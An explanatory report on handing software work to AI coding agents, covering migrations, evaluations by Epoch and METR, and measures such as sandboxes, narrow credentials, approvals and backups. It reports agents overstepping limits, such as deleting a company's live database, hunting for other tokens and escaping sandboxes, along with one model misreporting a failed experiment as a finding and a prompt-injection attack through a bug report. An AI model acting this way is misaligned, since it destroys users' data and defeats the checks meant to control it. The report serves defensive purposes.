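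Sumner had replaced everything at once because he thought a half-translated Bun would be painful to work with. Toub moved one component per pull request, directly in the main codebase, and GitHub shipped 135 releases during the migration. The 128 pull requests went through automatic tests and human review (InfoQ, *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite*, 2026). Moving one component at a time takes longer, but a fault shows up soon after the component that caused it is moved, and the team only has to restore the old version of that component. Microsoft used a similar approach for another product, Copilot Cowork, moving its runtime from Python to Rust while customers were using it (Jaloza, *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork*, 2026).

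GitHub advertised the migration of its Copilot runtime to Rust as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". In *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, Jovanović (2026) considers this true only in a narrow sense, because teammates of the engineer, Toub, connected the new runtime to other software and reviewed the work. He also points out that no human read all 800,000 lines. Besides making the code tidier, the migration made the runtime three to six times faster in its standard setup, according to GitHub's own measurements.

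### Why translation suits agents, and where it fails

A translation does well on three of the four questions. The requirement is clear because the new program should do whatever the old one does with a given input. The old program's tests provide the machine check, and a team can go back to the old version, which still exists. A translation does badly only on the question about dependence, and good tests can make up for a lot of that.

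Other projects have used the same advantage. In *Grit*, Chacon describes how agents ported Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code, to Rust. The port passes Git's whole test suite, which thousands of people built up over 20 years. Engineer's Codex adds that Airbnb and Asana used AI to move their tests to newer tools, dull work that both had long put off. Such a migration is harder to check than it looks because the tests themselves change, and a test that loses its most important line in the move will still pass.

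A translation is most likely to go wrong where the program does something that nobody wrote down. An old payroll program may round a figure in an odd way that the tax office now expects. If no test covers the rounding, an agent may remove it while tidying the code. According to Engineer's Codex, agents miss hidden behaviour of this kind. Bun's regressions were of this type, and more than a million checks had not covered them.

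The main reason to be careful about applying the Bun result to older systems is that many of them probably lack a test suite like Bun's. In a job advertisement, Microsoft gave its aim for replacing its C and C++ code by 2030 as "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers could modernize a multi-million-line codebase in months, and warns that board members in government and finance would love to believe it. Sumner has since exceeded Microsoft's target rate, which weakens the objection on speed. But he had spent five years on Bun and had a test suite. For old government and banking systems without one, writing the tests may be the larger part of the job.

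An agent has less information to work from when it builds something new. OpenAI's *Harness engineering* describes a product that agents wrote starting from an empty folder. In five months, with three engineers directing the work, it grew to about a million lines of code through about 1,500 merged pull requests. That was fast by earlier standards but far slower than the work on Bun. OpenAI's older model may explain part of the difference, but its engineers also had to work out what the product should do, which Sumner already knew.

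### What agents do well and what fails silently

**Boilerplate** is the routine code that most applications share, such as forms that save a record and pages that list them. Models have scored above 95% on simple, well-specified programming exercises for some time, and Michels and colleagues conclude that writing such code is no longer the difficult part. A test can confirm that the form saves the record, but the code can fail unnoticed on requirements the request didn't state, especially who may see the record, as happened at Moltbook.

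According to Michels and colleagues, the payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests a week in which its agents, called Minions, wrote all the code. Payments companies have good reason to be careful, so this suggests that Stripe has found many suitable tasks. The figure doesn't measure how large the changes are, how many later caused problems or how closely people read them.

The success rate is lower in an old and critical codebase. Microsoft used a coding agent for ten months on the runtime of .NET, its platform for building software. The runtime has millions of lines of code, and the team merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests. Some of the others were experiments or still waiting, so not all of them were failures, but a team should expect to throw away a fair amount of an agent's work on this kind of codebase.

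Migrations have the strongest record, for the reasons above, though they can silently break undocumented behaviour. Refactoring, which means reorganizing code without changing what it does, is harder to judge because tests can show that the behaviour stayed the same but not that the code became easier to change, which is the purpose of refactoring. Steinberger says his agents finished months' worth of refactoring in about five hours. But the analytics company GitClear, whose study Michels and colleagues cite, found that refactoring's share of all code changes fell by more than half as AI tools spread. People may be refactoring less because they read less of the code, although the study can't establish the cause.

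**Bug finding** is easy to check when the agent can supply an input that crashes the program. An AI system from the security company AISLE found all twelve of the previously unknown vulnerabilities fixed in January 2026 in OpenSSL, the encryption library behind much of the web. The maintainers accepted five of its proposed fixes. But AI can also raise false alarms. Anthropic's restricted model Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, and the maintainers agreed with one. They had already closed their reward programme for bug reports because AI-generated reports took up so much time. Missed bugs are harder to notice than false alarms, so a report that finds no bugs is weak evidence that code is safe.

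**Documentation** written by AI often reads well but is hard to check. In one study that Michels and colleagues describe, people rated AI-written descriptions of Java code as equal to or better than the programmers' own in 86.5% of cases. Another study found false statements in about a fifth of the comments early models wrote, and the usual automatic scores did not detect them. Newer models surely make fewer such errors. But an agent can't test prose by running it, except for any sample code it contains, so a wrong sentence in a manual can remain for years until somebody acts on it.

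AI tools for building **interfaces** are widely used but little studied. v0, which generates web pages from descriptions, had 4 million users by late 2025, but Michels and colleagues found no peer-reviewed measurements of how well current models handle layout, accessibility or different screen sizes. Automated tests can check that a button responds and that text stands out from its background. The person making the page will see a crooked layout at once, but is less likely to notice that a blind customer's screen reader skips the date field or that the keyboard covers the error message on a small phone. Whether the page feels right is a matter of taste, so the person who asked for it has to look at it and judge.

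Agents can also write tests, but weak tests do more harm than a clumsy page because tests are used to check other code.

### Six tasks on one booking site

The four questions give quite different answers for six jobs on the same appointment website.

| Task | Is the requirement complete? | Can a machine check it? | Does other code depend on it? | Can someone undo it? | How to hand it over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
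| Reword the cancel button | Yes | No, but a person can at a glance | No | Yes | Let the agent do it, then look at the page |
| Chart weekly bookings for the owner | Nearly; it must say who may open the page | Yes, against totals from the database | No | Yes, unless data leaks | Let the agent do it, then compare totals and try the page logged out |
| Upgrade the library that handles dates | Yes; behaviour should stay the same | Yes, if good tests exist | Yes, almost everything | Yes, if stored dates keep their format | Add missing tests first, then release in steps |
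| Rewrite the help page on cancellations | Yes, if the policy is in writing | Only links and examples | No, but customers rely on it | The page, not what customers did after reading it | Have someone who knows the policy read the draft |
| Merge duplicate customer records | No; two people can share a name and phone | Partly, by counting records | Yes | Only from a backup | Let the agent write the script, rehearse on a copy, approve the live run |
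| Charge half price for late cancellations | No | Yes, once someone lists the cases | Yes, invoices and accounts | The code, but each charge needs its own refund | Decide the rule first, test every case and read the code |

The size of the code is almost no help in deciding which of these tasks to hand over. The library upgrade might touch hundreds of files and still suit an agent better than the charge for late cancellations, which could fit in ten lines. Even a change to a button's wording can do harm. If the new text promises free cancellation, the owner may have to honour it.

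A successful trial is most misleading when the task is merging the duplicate records. The agent's script could combine 400 pairs correctly and then join the histories of a father and son who share a name, a phone number and an address. The total number of records would still look about right. If the owner notices the mistake a month later, restoring the backup would wipe out a month of new bookings.

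Automated tests can check the late-cancellation charge easily and reliably because it is arithmetic, but someone first has to define the correct charge. The owner still has to decide what happens when a customer cancels exactly 24 hours ahead, pays with a gift voucher, or cancels because the business changed the time. If the owner leaves these cases to the agent, it may well base both the rule and the tests on the same guess, and the tests will pass even if the guess is wrong.

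## Which decisions still need an expert

People often say that decisions like the rule for late cancellations take "expert judgement", a phrase that can easily come to mean whatever AI can't do yet. It is more useful to list the decisions it covers:

- deciding what to build when requirements conflict
- choosing structures that are costly to reverse, such as how a database records a sale
- knowing constraints that nobody has written down
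- deciding who may see or change what
- noticing that a plausible result is wrong

Not all of these decisions need a programmer. An engineer is usually the best person to design a database, but a receptionist may know more about what regular customers expect.

### A refund that passes its tests

Suppose the booking site sells single appointments for $50 and packages of ten for $400. The owner asks an agent to let customers cancel a package and get a refund for the appointments they haven't used. The agent charges the used appointments at the single price and refunds the rest, so that people can't buy a package, use a few appointments at the discounted price, and then cancel. A customer who has used four appointments gets $400 − (4 × $50) = $200.

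But under the contract, the business must refund each unused appointment at the $40 the customer paid, so it owes this customer 6 × $40 = $240. The refund from the agent's formula falls short by another $10 with every appointment used. The shortfall reaches $80 after eight appointments, when the formula gives a refund of zero. After nine, the formula would give minus $50, so the agent sets a minimum of zero and writes a test for that too.

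All the tests pass because the agent based them on its own reading of the request. An engineer who read every line would find tidy code and correct arithmetic, and the owner would see a refund arrive. To notice the fault, someone has to know the contract and think to compare the feature with it. This small feature involves all five decisions.

| Decision | In the refund feature | Why passing tests don't settle it |
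|---|---|---|
| What to build when requirements conflict | The owner wants instant refunds, but the accountant wants to approve any above $100 | Tests can confirm either rule |
| Which structure to choose | Whether each sale record keeps the price the customer paid | Refunds look right until the price of a package changes |
| What nobody has written down | The owner has told regulars that they can pass unused appointments to relatives | Nobody knew to write a test for it |
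| Who may do what | Whether receptionists can issue refunds | A test can check the rule only after someone has chosen it |
| Whether a plausible result is wrong | $200 looks like a reasonable refund | The tests contain the same mistake |

Mistakes in the database structure may be the hardest to fix. Correcting a wrong formula takes a minute, but if the database keeps only the current price of a package and the owner raises it to $450, someone has to search through payment records to find what earlier customers paid.

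An agent with a copy of the contract might well have caught the conflict, so some apparent poor judgement comes from missing information. The owner could reduce the risk by telling the agent to check every document about refunds before it writes anything. But the agent cannot look up a promise the owner made in person. And if it reports a conflict, someone with authority over the business has to decide whether to change the feature or offer new customers different terms.

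### What developers hand over and what they keep

Experienced developers seem to divide the work roughly this way. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, observed 13 of them working with agents and surveyed 99. The developers liked the speed and handed over straightforward, well-described tasks. They kept control of the design and used their expertise to direct and check the agents, because they still cared about software quality.

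Anthropic found a similar division among its own staff in August 2025, when it surveyed 132 engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. According to *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (2025), they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. They preferred to delegate tasks that were easy to check, unimportant or boring, and kept decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organization.

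People also keep work for reasons that have nothing to do with AI's limits. *AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 860 developers for Microsoft, found strong demand for help with coding, testing and chores such as documentation. The developers were much less willing to give up work tied to their identity or relationships, such as mentoring. A developer may hold on to design partly because they enjoy it, so these surveys are weak evidence about what a model could do.

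The division of work between people and AI has already shifted. At Anthropic, design and planning rose from about 1% of Claude Code use to about 10% between February and August 2025. A year later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described agents that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People at OpenAI still set the priorities, chose which results to pursue and decided whether to deploy a system. OpenAI has an interest in showing that people remain in charge, but its account fits the pattern in the surveys. People now delegate much longer tasks, but the decisions they keep have changed less.

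### Epoch's trial of AI on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested whether models could do its employees' work. Its October 2026 trial used 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models received about the same background information as a new employee, plus its own workspace and Google account (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

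Epoch graded the results by hand against the standards it applies to its staff. Each score is the percentage of requirements the work met, and only 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn in *We tried to automate Epoch* that this does not mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. If an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

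In a failure much like the refund, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Its figures may have been accurate, but someone had to suspect the experiment itself to notice the mistake.

Epoch published a second set of results, for newer models, in November. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

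Hong also reports that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, had trouble picking out the important findings and relied on their first attempts. An engineer choosing how to store sales data would usually compare two or three designs and consider what each would make difficult later. A model that keeps its first design may produce something that works but is hard to change.

The models also rated their own output above better work by people. This makes it risky to replace an expert reviewer with a second AI, since a model that overrates its own refund rule will not reliably reject it. Sceptical instructions like those Sumner gave his reviewing agents may help, but a new feature lacks the ready-made tests that Bun had.

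The trial is a limited guide to software work because it covered only a handful of tasks at one employer, few of which involved building software. It was also stricter than an ordinary first week at work, when a new employee can ask questions and correct a draft after comments. A model that fails alone may still be very useful to someone who can spot its mistakes. But one attempt without help is a fair test for work that nobody will check.

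### METR's tests of judgement

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the "time horizon", the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Its researchers estimate how long skilled people take on each of a large set of tasks, test a model on the same tasks, and work out how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. A horizon of a week therefore doesn't mean that someone can rely on the model for a week's work, since it would be expected to fail at half of the tasks of that length.

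The title of METR's 20 November 2026 update describes the relevant capabilities as "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. This time horizon has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year.

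Most of this progress comes from tasks that a computer can grade. METR also tried tasks that a computer can't grade, including asking models to design new tests of AI that its researchers might use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff who scored the designs considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

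Models' judgement has improved somewhat. According to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". But METR has few tasks of this kind, so nobody can yet calculate a doubling time for judgement. Most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates.

Epoch's scores measure how far finished work falls short of what one employer would accept. METR's horizon tracks how quickly models are improving at long tasks with clear answers, but a model could have a horizon of a month and still never question the refund rule. METR's tasks on designing tests come closer to that kind of judgement. Neither organization asked a model to settle a dispute between an owner and an accountant, or to decide which staff may open a customer's file. Applying their results to those decisions is reasonable,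 but only as an analogy.

METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the measure's tasks are "cleaner" than real work. Models also score lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test does. For example, the refund feature would pass the automatic test without meeting the customer's needs.

### Whether the boundary keeps moving

The skills we call judgement may simply be the ones models will learn next. The Bun translation made Schluntz's advice about leaf nodes out of date within about a year, so anyone who had built a career on the difference between edge and core would have benefited from it only briefly.

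AI has also improved at freelance work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI can complete paid online projects from start to finish, including web applications, data analysis and architecture. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. The newest model tested, Claude Fable 5, scored almost twice as high as Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%.

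Epoch's results also suggest that the tasks models fail today may not always need an expert. The leading score rose by 17 points between its October and November reports, though some of that could be chance because there were so few tasks. Epoch has removed one task from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first try, and the group now partly automates that step in its daily work.

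Other evidence from 2026 suggests slower progress outside benchmarks. In February, the researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own work, as he describes in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that looked acceptable at first, but it had so many problems of style and accuracy that he would rather have started again. He gave AI a 5% chance of doing this task well enough by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by about late 2028 or early 2029. The November results are consistent with that forecast, but they are only a weak test of it because he already expected AI to fail this year.

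Data from inside AI companies is more informative. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes figures from OpenAI's second report on its research, published in November. Agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a finished model to answer users. These failures suggest that people are still needed for some coding as well as for judgement. Programmers can usually test and time inference code, so agents evidently still struggle with difficult work even when it can be checked.

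In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to calculate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. By Faisal's account, that length is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's results are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times longer. Naam adds that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing.

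The ratios probably exaggerate the difference in ability. Employees may do the easy jobs themselves or stop counting them as tasks, and they tend to give agents harder work as the agents improve, which keeps the success rate down. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions that a busy researcher may not write. But a business that hands over real work will often give vague instructions too, so the internal figures are the better guide to how much checking it will need.

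More capable models will help with some of these five decisions more than others. Choosing a database structure and noticing a wrong result depend largely on knowledge and reasoning, so better models should take over more of both. Agents miss unwritten constraints partly because they lack information, and a company can help by writing the constraints down or letting an agent read its messages and contracts. When requirements conflict, an agent can explain the consequences and recommend a compromise, but somebody with authority must choose, because the owner and the accountant may both understand the refund rule perfectly and still want different things. Somebody with authority must also decide who gets access, because the right answer depends on whom the business trusts and what it has promised its customers.

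Mistakes may also get harder to notice as models improve. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He says its weaknesses are no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts, which makes them harder to describe. A reviewer who has learned to look for obvious errors will find fewer of them and may approve a mistake that only a specialist would recognize.

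### What automation does to the value of expertise

If agents take over most of the typing, programmers could become more or less valuable. The economists Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that this depends on which part of a job a machine takes over.

A job consists of several tasks, and an employer needs someone who can do the hardest of them. If a machine takes over the routine tasks, the worker spends more of the day on work that few people can do. Pay then tends to rise, but fewer people qualify for the job and employment falls. If the machine takes over the expert tasks instead, more people can do the remaining work, so employment tends to grow while pay falls.

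Autor and Thompson found both patterns in US occupations over about four decades. Computers took over much of the routine work of accounting clerks, who became fewer and better paid. For inventory clerks, computers took over more of the skilled part of the job, and the occupation grew while its pay declined. Both groups used computers, so exposure to automation alone is a poor guide to what will happen to a job's pay.

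Programming can be expert or routine work, depending on who is doing it. A senior engineer responsible for a payment system spends part of the week writing code that is routine for them, and handing it to an agent leaves more time for the five decisions. A junior programmer may have been hired to turn clear specifications into working code, and for that person the same agent has taken over the expert part of the job. Autor and Thompson make the general point that one task can be expert work in one occupation and routine in another.

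The theory therefore predicts fewer, better-paid people in charge of large production systems and many more, lower-paid people making small applications. The second group already exists among the customers of app builders. Anthropic's staff study describes a milder version inside a company, where engineers use Claude for work outside their specialism, such as building interfaces. But this evidence doesn't show what has happened to programmers' pay, and the historical data ends before coding agents existed.

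Making an app also differs in an important way from the jobs that became easier to enter. A new inventory clerk can presumably do the tasks that the computer leaves. But Acevedo could publish Enrichlead without knowing how to protect its keys, because the app appeared to work. AI had made it much easier for a beginner to start, but it left a part of the job that the beginner didn't know about. Lower pay for making such apps would therefore be weak evidence that they need little expertise.

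The prediction could also change quickly. If models become good at choosing structures and finding mistakes, senior engineers will start to lose expert tasks too. For now, Epoch's results and OpenAI's figures suggest that programming on important systems is closer to the accounting clerk's case, losing its routine work first. That judgement is about the end of 2026, so it is more useful for staffing next month's release than for planning a ten-year career.

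### Whether delegation weakens the people who check

Programmers have traditionally acquired much of their expert judgement by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. In January 2026, Anthropic published *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a randomized trial of what happens when AI does some of that work. The trial involved 52 software engineers, mostly junior, who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All of them had to complete short programming tasks with Trio, but only half could use an AI assistant.

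Everyone then took a quiz on the ideas they had just used. The group with AI averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the group without it, and the largest difference was on questions about debugging. People with AI finished the task about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was too small to rule out chance.

Participants who left the coding entirely to AI tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain concepts did much better. This part of the result is weaker because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who could use AI, but participants chose how to use it. The engineers who asked for explanations may have been more curious and might have learned more anyway.

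The trial is good evidence that delegating an unfamiliar task can reduce what a person learns from it, but not that experienced engineers lose skills they already have. Participants took the quiz right after a short exercise, so the results don't show how a year of using agents affects skills, or whether the AI group would have caught up with practice. The assistant was a chat tool that answered questions alongside the code. A coding agent that completes the whole task could leave people with less to learn from, but the trial did not test one.

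Somebody outside the model still needs to be able to judge its work, even though a company might reasonably decide to rely on an agent to know how Trio works. The models Epoch tested preferred their own work to better human work. Anthropic's study of its own staff describes a "paradox of supervision": using Claude well requires supervising it, which takes coding skills that may fade from using it too much.

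The risk differs across the five decisions. An engineer who has never struggled with Trio may miss a concurrency bug, or a design that will make such bugs common. The same engineer can still read a contract and see that a customer should receive $240. A company that wants people to be able to check difficult code later therefore has a reason to let junior engineers write some of it themselves, even when an agent would finish sooner.

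## Limiting what an agent can damage

An engineer who can recognize a dangerous command can stop it only if they see it before it runs. In spring 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, with one request to the startup's hosting company, Railway. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same request destroyed the backups and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*.

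The agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the agent had found the token on a developer's machine. PocketOS had created the token only to add and remove web addresses. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes the founder, Jeremy Crane, as saying that nobody at the company knew it could also delete live data.

A team can put five limits in place before the first prompt: a sandbox, separate development and production environments, narrow credentials that expire, approval for irreversible actions, and backups the agent can't reach. These help no matter what causes the agent's mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four possible causes. An agent may go further than the user wanted while trying to help, misjudge what a command will affect, follow instructions that an attacker planted, or pursue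 a goal of its own. Anthropic says it doesn't currently see agents pursuing their own goals in practice, though it tests every model for this.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

An instruction such as "do not touch production" can't block a command, and neither could the warnings Lemkin gave Replit's agent. It makes a harmful command less likely, but the model has to apply it correctly every time, including hours later when an error seems to call for a quick fix. The model also has to identify production correctly, because an agent that mistakes the live database for the test copy may delete it while apparently following the rule.

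If the agent's account doesn't have permission to delete data, the database rejects delete commands, whatever led the model to issue them. Instructions are still useful, for instance to tell the agent which database to use for tests, but they can't replace these permission limits.

Withholding a permission from an agent works only if the agent can't find credentials elsewhere that grant it. Anthropic's incident log describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* adds that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal. Claude models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task.

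### A sandbox

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files a program can change and which network addresses it can contact. The operating system or a virtual machine enforces the limits, so a bad command can't damage the rest of the computer or send files to an unapproved address.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in a sandbox by default. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that network access starts switched off, that Codex can change files only in its workspace, and that the project's saved history is read-only. Claude Code also has a sandbox, but users have to turn it on. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, commands inside it can write only to the project folder but can read most of the computer unless the user restricts read access.

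Anthropic warns that file limits and network limits depend on each other. An agent could send out a private key it had read if the network were open, or alter the system to gain a network connection if its file access were unrestricted.

The main drawback of a sandbox is compatibility. Docker, a common tool for packaging software, doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, and someone has to approve each new site that a tool needs to contact. Sandboxes can also fail without anyone noticing. If its sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, although a team can change this setting. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so the agent's built-in file tools and its control of the screen need separate limits.

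Willison (2026) complains that makers rarely document their sandboxes well enough for him to know how far to trust them, though he praises Anthropic's account as an exception. Before relying on a sandbox, a team can at least test it by trying a forbidden action, such as writing a file outside the project. OpenAI provides a command for such tests.

### Separate environments and narrow credentials

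A sandbox on a laptop doesn't protect a remote database if the agent can log in to it. A development environment should therefore have its own database, keys and made-up customer records, so that experiments don't touch live data. Lemkin's app on Replit lacked this separation. Anthropic's log includes a similar near miss, in which an agent tried to restructure a production database.

The second environment costs money and has to be kept up to date, and some faults appear only with real data. Copying the live data across may reveal those faults, but it exposes customers' details to every agent that works there. A leftover connection can also let a test affect live services. The booking site's test version might have its own database but still use the live email account, so a test of the reminder feature would email every real customer.

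Credentials need limits on both what they can do and how long they last. A token that could only change web addresses could not have deleted PocketOS's database. An expiry date would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it.

Jha and colleagues recommend deriving permissions from the task, so an agent asked to fix a failing test can't also change the release process. They also want a separate service to issue a short-lived credential for each operation, so the agent never holds a lasting secret. Some products already do part of this. The cloud version of Codex makes secrets available while it installs a project's software, then removes them before the agent starts. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, keeps the user's credentials outside its virtual machine and gets a limited token for each session.

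Narrow credentials take time to set up, and work stops when they expire. People therefore grant too much access to avoid delays, and agents can do the same. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing, it chose a role with full administrative control, and an automatic check caught the error. Customers can also restrict access only as far as their host allows. Railway said after the deletion that it would reassess how finely customers can limit their tokens.

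### Approval for irreversible actions

Some dangerous actions are part of the agent's job, such as deleting a customer's records at the customer's request. An approval prompt pauses the agent before such an action until a person allows or refuses it. But people pay less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grows, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier accounts. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. OpenAI had a separate agent review such requests, and it approved about 99% of them, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

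An experiment by Anthropic is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with approval fatigue. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers. Anthropic also published the result to support an automated replacement for these prompts. Even so, a team would be unwise to assume its own people catch most dangerous commands.

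Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its commands without checking them closely, and reviewing the code afterwards won't undo a harmful command. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

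People also avoid approval prompts by writing broad rules. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which can do almost anything the user can. Rules written in advance may not work better than prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either approving each action or leaving the decisions to a model.

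Anthropic and OpenAI now offer automated reviewers, and Anthropic made its reviewer the default for individual and small-team subscribers in August 2026. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a command. In the experiment with testers, the reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misclassified the user's words as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" does not authorize overwriting its history. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

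### Asking about every command or closing the environment

A team can reduce the number of approval requests by letting the agent act freely inside a sandbox and ask only when it needs to leave. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the other 720. A reviewing agent instead approved 713 of them and refused seven. The working agent found a safer alternative for four of the seven, and the other three went to the user.

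Someone who sees three permission prompts has time to read them, but would probably miss some of the seven bad ones if they had to answer 720. Anthropic's sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%. If too many routine actions still need review, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises first adjusting the sandbox's limits, for example by adding a specific scratch folder, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve more. Mistakes inside the sandbox usually do little harm if the agent saves its work in small steps that the team can undo.

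Frequent approval prompts can catch actions that a sandbox permits but the user didn't intend. An engineer who watches the agent may also notice it drifting from the task. Anthropic found that experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more. Watching an agent takes skill and sustained attention, and it becomes impractical with several agents at once. For long or unattended jobs, a closed environment with a few approval prompts for actions that reach outside it is the better choice. Asking about every command makes more sense in a short session on a system that the team can't close off.

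The remaining prompts should state the consequence in plain language. "Permanently delete 1,200 customer records from the live site" is easier to judge than the command that would do it. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but the gap suggests they consider proposals they can understand. People who can't read commands gain little from approving them, which is why Anthropic gave Cowork a fixed boundary.

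### Backups the agent can't reach

Railway kept PocketOS's backups in the same storage volume as the database, so deleting the volume destroyed both. A backup protects against an agent only if the agent cannot find a credential that would let it delete the backup. The simplest arrangement is to keep a copy in a separate account whose password is not on any machine the agent uses.

A delay before deletion also helps. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Abdelwahab points out on Railway's blog that agents tend to use the interfaces for programs, so they were bypassing protections designed for people. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

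The copies cost money to store, and restoring one loses any bookings made since it was taken. Point-in-time recovery avoids most of this loss. It keeps a continuous record of changes, which a team can use to rebuild the database as it was just before the deletion.

Restoring a backup has risks too. Railway warns that restoring one of its volume backups removes any newer ones, so a team that picks the wrong date in a hurry could make matters worse. Teams should practise a full restore before giving an agent access to anything important.

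### When something the agent reads redirects it

Agents read bug reports, web pages and software package documentation as well as the user's request. The model receives all of this as one stream of text, with no enforced separation between instructions and information. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker exploits this by placing text where the model will treat it as an instruction. For example, if the booking site's owner asks an agent to handle customers' bug reports, one report might contain a request addressed to the agent.

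Jha and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a public bug report on GitHub led an agent to read a private codebase and publish its contents. The agent had permission for each step. To explain how such attacks spread, they identify five trust boundaries, which are points where one part of the system relies on what another part sends:

- **Human and agent:** the user passes requests and approvals to the agent.
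- **Agent and model:** the agent sends the request and project text to the model, which returns its output.
- **Agent and tools:** the agent runs commands and calls other programs.
- **Local machine and cloud:** code, data and credentials move between the developer's computer and online services.
- **Agent and ecosystem:** the agent brings in packages and plugins made by other people.

A malicious bug report reaches the model as text, but the harm happens when the agent calls a tool. A defence can therefore try to recognize the malicious text or restrict what the tool can do. Jha and colleagues reviewed 142 studies and found that most defences depend on a model's judgement, such as a classifier that decides whether a passage is an instruction. Malicious instructions are especially hard to recognize in software projects, because genuine documentation is also full of instructions, including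 commands to install software.

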